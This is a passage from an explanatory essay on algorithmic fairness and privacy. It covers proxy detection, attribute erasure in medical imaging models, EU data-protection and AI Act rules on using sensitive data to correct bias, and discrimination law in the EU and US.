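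Setting B instead of a fixed percentage treats small and large groups alike. With a fixed threshold of 95%, a value would need a strength of 19 to count as a proxy for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so proxies for small minorities would almost never be counted.

Looking for the maximum also catches cases that averages miss. In one synthetic example, 1% of people had a certain value of a feature, and 92% of them belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The correlation between the feature and the group was 0.19 because the other 99% of people diluted it. A flexible model could still treat that 1% differently.

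The method requires developers to choose how finely to divide a numerical feature, and very small ranges will cross the threshold by chance. Lenders also rarely know applicants' race and often estimate it from surname and address. Errors in these estimates mean that a true share of 95% might appear as 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails for features such as postcode, which overlap with the information used to estimate race.

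A more serious weakness is that the test examines one feature at a time. The four résumé clues each have a strength of 3, far below 19, but together they reach 81. Features that are harmless alone can even be decisive in combination, like the two numbers in the earlier example of four points with equal averages. Sharma acknowledges this limitation and recommends also checking outcomes across groups.

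A high threshold can also let through a single feature that is enough to cause bias. The lender's postcode feature has a strength of only 4, so it would pass a threshold of 19 and still reproduce the whole disparity in approvals.

Sharma offers an alternative to deleting a flagged feature, which is to add a correction calculated from the applicant's other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

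Training fits g so that the adjusted feature passes the test. In Californian census data, low educational attainment was a proxy for one racial category, which made up 29% of people with low attainment but 12% of the population. One adjustment lowered the 29% share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that would have been lost by deleting the feature.

The test has the same blind spot here, because the final model receives all the other features along with the adjusted one. It therefore has the information to calculate g and subtract it, undoing the correction. Together, the inputs reveal exactly as much about race as before, even though the adjusted feature passes on its own. An ordinary model may not learn to undo the correction, but the test can't rule that out.

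### Why the cause of a gap is hard to isolate

The résumé experiments identify causes well because the researchers changed one thing and held the rest fixed, though they had to invent the change. Field data record real consequences, but several possible causes usually vary together, so their effects are hard to separate.

If one group more often arrives at hospital through the emergency department, where staff use portable X-ray machines, it may differ from other groups in image quality, in how sick its members are and in how carefully doctors recorded their diagnoses. Any of these differences could cause a model to miss more disease in this group. If a developer erases race from the model's learned features and the gap narrows, the erasure may have worked by removing information about the X-ray machine. If the gap remains, the cause may be the recorded diagnoses, which erasure doesn't change.

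Some of the outcomes needed to check equalized odds are also unobserved in deployed systems. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A company can count the people it accepts from each group, but not the good candidates it turned away.

Fairness results from one dataset or hospital may not hold in another. Askari and Golnari repeated their fairness measurements on a second X-ray collection, where the gaps were small and followed a different pattern, and decided not to combine the two. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2024), who found that fairness gaps do not necessarily carry over from one hospital to another.

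A company could separate the causes by randomly assigning users to a version of its system with the attribute or one without it. This would show how withholding the attribute affects actual people. Beattie and colleagues were well placed to run this experiment, but they kept their work offline because they considered reducing gender bias in a live system too sensitive.

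## How removing bias differs from protecting personal data

A company that removes names from résumés or gender from a recommender may want to treat groups fairly, to keep personal information from people with no legitimate reason to know it, or both. The second is an aim of data protection law. Because one edit can serve both purposes, developers can easily mistake success at one for success at the other.

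| | Protecting personal data | Removing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Someone learns or uses sensitive information about a person | Members of a group get worse decisions or suffer more errors |
| Test | Can anyone infer the attribute? | Do decisions or errors differ between groups? |
| Usual remedy | Collect less data, keep it for less time, restrict access | Measure results by group and correct them |

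The aims overlap where a decision-maker would discriminate on purpose, since an employer who can't find out an applicant's religion can't hold it against them. But the remedies conflict. A lender that never records religion protects its applicants from leaks, but it then can't count how often its model refuses Muslims who would have repaid. A breach of privacy can also harm people without any decision about them, as when a hospital accidentally publishes its patients' HIV results.

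### Private decisions and accurate decisions

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in group A and 300 in group B are qualified. One lender approves 450 people from each group and makes as few mistakes as that allows. Another approves exactly the qualified applicants.

| | Approve 45% of each group | Approve exactly the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 450 | 600 |
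| Approved, group B | 450 | 300 |
| Chance that an approved person is in group A | 50% | 67% |
| Share of qualified people approved, group A | 75% | 100% |
| Share of qualified people approved, group B | 100% | 100% |
| Share of unqualified people approved, group A | 0% | 0% |
| Share of unqualified people approved, group B | 21% | 0% |

The first lender passes the privacy test because its decision reveals nothing about an applicant's group. But it refuses 150 qualified people in group A and none in group B. Zhao and Gordon's bound shows that more careful selection wouldn't help.

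The second lender makes no mistakes and satisfies equalized odds, but its decisions do reveal something about applicants' groups. Someone who guesses "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused will be right 65% of the time. To prevent this, the lender would have to make errors.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, which is mathematically the same as requiring that decisions reveal nothing about group membership, so this criterion and the privacy test always give the same result for a set of decisions. The conflict arises with equalized odds and other criteria that take the true outcome into account.

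The first lender's decisions can also reveal a person's group to an observer who knows whether that person repays. Suppose qualified people repay and unqualified people default. The 150 unqualified people the first lender approved are all in group B, so a borrower who defaults must belong to group B. Someone it refused who later repays a loan from another bank must belong to group A. The second lender's decisions add nothing to what repayment already reveals. Whether a decision or a representation leaks the attribute therefore depends on what else the observer knows.

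### What a diagnosis reveals and what an X-ray adds

In November 2026, He and colleagues built their privacy tests around this distinction. If a hospital authorises a research partner to learn a patient's diagnosis, the partner can also infer whatever follows from the diagnosis. The researchers call this imputation and don't count it as a leak. They count only what the representation also reveals about the attribute among people with the same diagnosis.

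Their main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around the lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier invasive treatment. The two go together. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax, or 88.05%, compared with 10.91% of the images without one. The diagnosis alone therefore identifies tubes with an AUROC of

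0.5 + (0.8805 − 0.1091)/2 = 0.886

An attack on the representations that scores above 0.886 proves that they add information, but a lower score doesn't show whether they do.

The table gives AUROCs for attacks on the X-ray model RAD-DINO, using the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network. In the second row, the attacker also has each patient's diagnosis.

| | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
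|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Inferring a tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still pick out patients with tubes fairly well among those with the same diagnosis. A hospital that compared 0.804 with 0.886 would miss this and conclude that LEACE had left nothing beyond what the diagnosis implies. The overall figures also misleadingly make task-conditional LEACE look leakier than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804) because it preserves the permitted inference, while the second row shows almost no difference between the two.

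The overall test misses the leak because LEACE made the scores of patients with different diagnoses harder to compare. These comparisons dominate the overall AUROC when task and attribute are strongly associated, so disrupting them lowers the AUROC even if the attribute is still readable within each diagnosis. Some of this linear leak is unavoidable, according to a theorem in the same paper.

The privacy edit also made the errors less equal. Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition with an AUROC of 0.949, and untreated ones with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.614 and 0.808, so patients with tubes went from being easier to diagnose to being harder. Some of their original advantage arose because a classifier can use the tube itself as a shortcut, but correcting for that would not lower the AUROC nearly as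 far as 0.614. With task-conditional LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.854. Neural networks lost little accuracy overall with either method.

Orthogonalization, another privacy method, also made the attribute it was meant to hide easier to detect. It calculates the average difference in representations between people with and without the attribute and subtracts it from everyone who has the attribute. In the loan example, suppose each person's representation is a single number, 1 for qualified and 0 for unqualified, so it contains no information about group beyond what qualification implies. The average is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so orthogonalization subtracts 0.3 from everyone in group A. The scores become 0.7 and −0.3 in group A but stay at 1 and 0 in group B, so each score now identifies the person's group. LEACE produced the same four values in the earlier lending example.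 On the X-rays, orthogonalization raised a neural network's AUROC for finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the model, compared with doing nothing.

In the celebrity photographs, the results depended on how strongly the attributes were associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the leak among people with the same task label, measured as AUROC above 0.5. But the gap between the overall test and the within-label test averaged only about 0.003, and 0.008 to 0.010 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations. For that third, task-conditional LEACE recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost on comparisons between groups. For weakly associated pairs it did very slightly worse than LEACE, and over all 85 pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction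 for the number of tests.

The evidence from real medical data covers one attribute at one hospital. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so the figures for that group are rough. Neither kind of LEACE stops a nonlinear attacker, and He and colleagues advise hospitals concerned about such attackers to use access restrictions and data use agreements as well. These ordinary privacy measures would not correct unequal errors.

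### The GDPR and inferred attributes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Article 9 prohibits the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation.

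Sex and age aren't on the GDPR's list of special categories of data, although discrimination law covers both. A European company can therefore record applicants' gender under the GDPR's ordinary rules to check a hiring model for bias, but recording their ethnicity, religion or disability for the same purpose falls under the prohibition on processing special categories.

Leaving out the sensitive field doesn't necessarily avoid Article 9. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court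 ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

The Court rejected a narrower reading of the GDPR because it would have weakened protection for some kinds of sensitive data. That reading was possible because the GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but "concerning" sexual orientation, and the second word could suggest a more direct link.

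The judgment is hard to apply to machine learning, where nearly every piece of data reveals a little about the others. The name of someone's partner usually reveals their sexual orientation. An approval from the second lender only raises the probability that an applicant belongs to group A from one half to two thirds, and the Court set no threshold for how much is enough. Certainty isn't required, because the Court held in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the customer might be buying it for someone else. A language listed on a résumé, which identified ethnicity almost perfectly in Tan and colleagues' experiment, is much more likely to fall under Article 9 than a single approval.

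A representation of an identifiable patient is still personal data under the GDPR after a developer has removed every trace of ethnicity from it. Erasure can help a company show that it passes on no more information than its purpose requires. A recovery test is the relevant evidence for that, but it is much weaker evidence that the company treats its patients equally.

### Permission to use sensitive data against bias

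Most removal methods need data on people's protected attributes, and so does checking whether outcomes became more equal. Because Article 9 restricts the use of such data, it makes it harder to remove bias as well as to cause it.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them). Article 10(5) allowed them to use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring and lending. The exception didn't cover companies that only used such systems, or developers of systems outside the high-risk class.

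*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The European Parliament adopted the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). It came into force on 27 July. Providers and users of any AI system or model can now rely on the exception if the bias they are looking for is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. One example in the preamble is tools that score applications for public permits.

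The exception comes with these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
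- The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". EU data protection authorities objected in January, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers then restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

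How much a company may do under the first condition depends on what it wants to find out. It can test whether a hiring model reacts to names by inventing matched applicants, as Karvonen and Marks did, without using data on anyone's ethnicity. But invented applicants can't show how often the model rejects real people from each group who would have done the job well. Measuring that requires real outcomes and real group labels, so the company has a much stronger case for strict necessity.

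The deletion condition works well when a bias stays corrected. But in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, most of the bias returned when they retrained the last layer of a model on the original data. A company that updates its model every few months may have to ask people for the same sensitive information each time, or argue that it hasn't finished correcting the bias.

The permission already applies, but most of the duties it is meant to support do not yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias, to 2027 and 2028. For everyone else, Article 4a explicitly states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Companies can therefore still avoid learning about bias by not collecting the data.

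A second proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself and is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they also want the GDPR to state that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" to use personal data in developing and running AI, without asking for consent. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. Under the current GDPR, a legitimate interest is not enough to use special category data, so a company that wants to check for ethnic bias still needs an exception such as Article 4a.

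### Discrimination law and unequal effects

Discrimination law concerns how decisions affect people, regardless of what the decision-maker knew about them. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means.

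Discrimination law can apply even when nobody infers a person's attributes, as the 2015 Bulgarian case *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* shows. An electricity company had mounted its meters more than six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but less than two metres above the ground elsewhere. Customers in the district couldn't easily read their meters, and the practice made them look like thieves. The company applied it to the whole district without sorting customers by ethnicity. The shopkeeper who complained wasn't Roma, but the Court of Justice held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. Erasing ethnicity from the company's customer records would not have prevented the harm, because the company treated customers according to where they lived.

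US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, lets workers challenge a neutral employment practice because of its effects. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

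A traditional rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. If the 2,000 loan applicants were applying for jobs, selecting exactly the qualified people would give a ratio of 30/60, or 0.5, and fail this test, while selecting 45% of each group would pass. The rule therefore follows demographic parity rather than equalized odds. It is only a first step, however, and an employer who could prove that its selection was perfectly accurate would have a strong defence.

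An employer can't always fix a low ratio by treating the groups differently. The 1991 amendments prohibit adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex, religion or national origin. This is a problem for models like those of Lohaus and colleagues, which in effect applied a different standard to each group.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue their employers under the Civil Rights Act, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. In practice, the burden of proof has moved to individual applicants, who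 rarely have the figures by group that such a claim requires.

### The argument over collecting sensitive data

In their 2016 paper *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination in data-driven decision models*, Indrė Žliobaitė and Bart Custers argued that minimising sensitive data and preventing discrimination are contradictory goals. They showed with ordinary regression that a developer may need the protected attribute to build a model that doesn't discriminate, not only to audit it afterwards, even if the finished model never receives the attribute.

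In an invented example, a company has paid its staff €2,000 a month, plus €500 if they have a degree and minus €400 if they belong to group B. Groups A and B are the same size, and 75% of group A and 25% of group B have degrees. A developer deletes the group column and fits a model that predicts pay from degrees.

People with degrees, three quarters of whom are in group A, earned €2,400 on average. People without degrees, three quarters of whom are in group B, earned €1,700. The model therefore estimates that a degree is worth €700. The extra €200 is part of the penalty for group B, counted as part of the value of a degree.

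If the developer includes the group column while fitting the model, regression separates the €500 from the €400. The developer can then drop the group term and spread its amount evenly across everyone. Pay is then €1,800 plus €500 for a degree, and it can be calculated without knowing anyone's group.

| | Average pay gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Past salaries | €650 |
| Model fitted without the group column | €350 |
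| Model fitted with the column, group term dropped afterwards | €250 |

The remaining €250 comes entirely from the difference in degrees. The regression can't show whether that gap is fair. The method also assumes that the €400 is discrimination. If, for example, group B had fewer years of experience and the records left this out, that would explain part of the "penalty".

In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), written while the AI Act was still a draft, Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that in many circumstances the GDPR bars organisations from using special category data to prevent discrimination. Explicit consent is one possible exception, but it must be freely given, and a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

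They give arguments for and against creating an exception. An exception would let organisations find discrimination that they would otherwise miss, and might give people more reason to trust systems that someone has tested. But merely storing such data intrudes on privacy. Thieves can steal it, and the organisation can misuse it or be tempted to find new purposes for it. Having the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct the bias.

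Personal data has been used for harmful new purposes before. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. A safeguard that depends on the good intentions of whoever holds the data offers little protection if someone else takes control of it.

These objections are strongest against a permanent record of everybody's ethnicity, which an audit doesn't usually need. With 100 people from each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between approval rates of 60% and 30% is about 13 percentage points, so the 30-point gap would be clear. For approval rates of 45% and 40%, reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 750 people per group. An organisation can often do the audit with a voluntary survey of a sample, then delete the answers. However, people who distrust the organisation may not reply, and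 they may be the ones it has treated worst.

Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses to avoid the dispute offers less privacy than it seems to, because after the Lithuanian judgment the estimates are likely to be special category data too. Estimates are also less accurate. If they are wrong for 10% of each of two equally large groups, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, approval rates of 60% and 30% will appear as 57% and 33%. In practice the errors are often related to the decisions. For example, a member of a minority who lives in a mostly White district is more likely to be misclassified and may also be more likely to get a loan.

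On balance, Žliobaitė and Custers have the better argument about what a developer needs to know, but that doesn't mean the developer has to hold the data. The UK government's 2023 report on demographic data discusses intermediaries that would keep people's answers and run checks for a company. In the EU, the condition that no other party may receive or access the data makes this difficult if the company collects the data first. An intermediary that collected the answers itself would be in a better position, though it would still need its own legal basis.

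Cryptography can go further, so that nobody holds the answers. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed this in *Blind Justice* (2018), using secure multi-party computation. In a simple version, each applicant writes 1 for belonging to group B and 0 otherwise, then splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 734 and −733 for a 1. The lender gets one part and a regulator the other, and neither part alone reveals the applicant's answer. To count the approved members of group B, the lender and regulator each total their parts for everyone approved, then add the two totals together.

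This protects the individual answers and still allows a comparison of approval rates, but it can't detect dishonest answers. If the lender approved only one person in a branch, the total for that branch reveals that person's group, so the two parties have to agree in advance not to calculate totals for small numbers of people.
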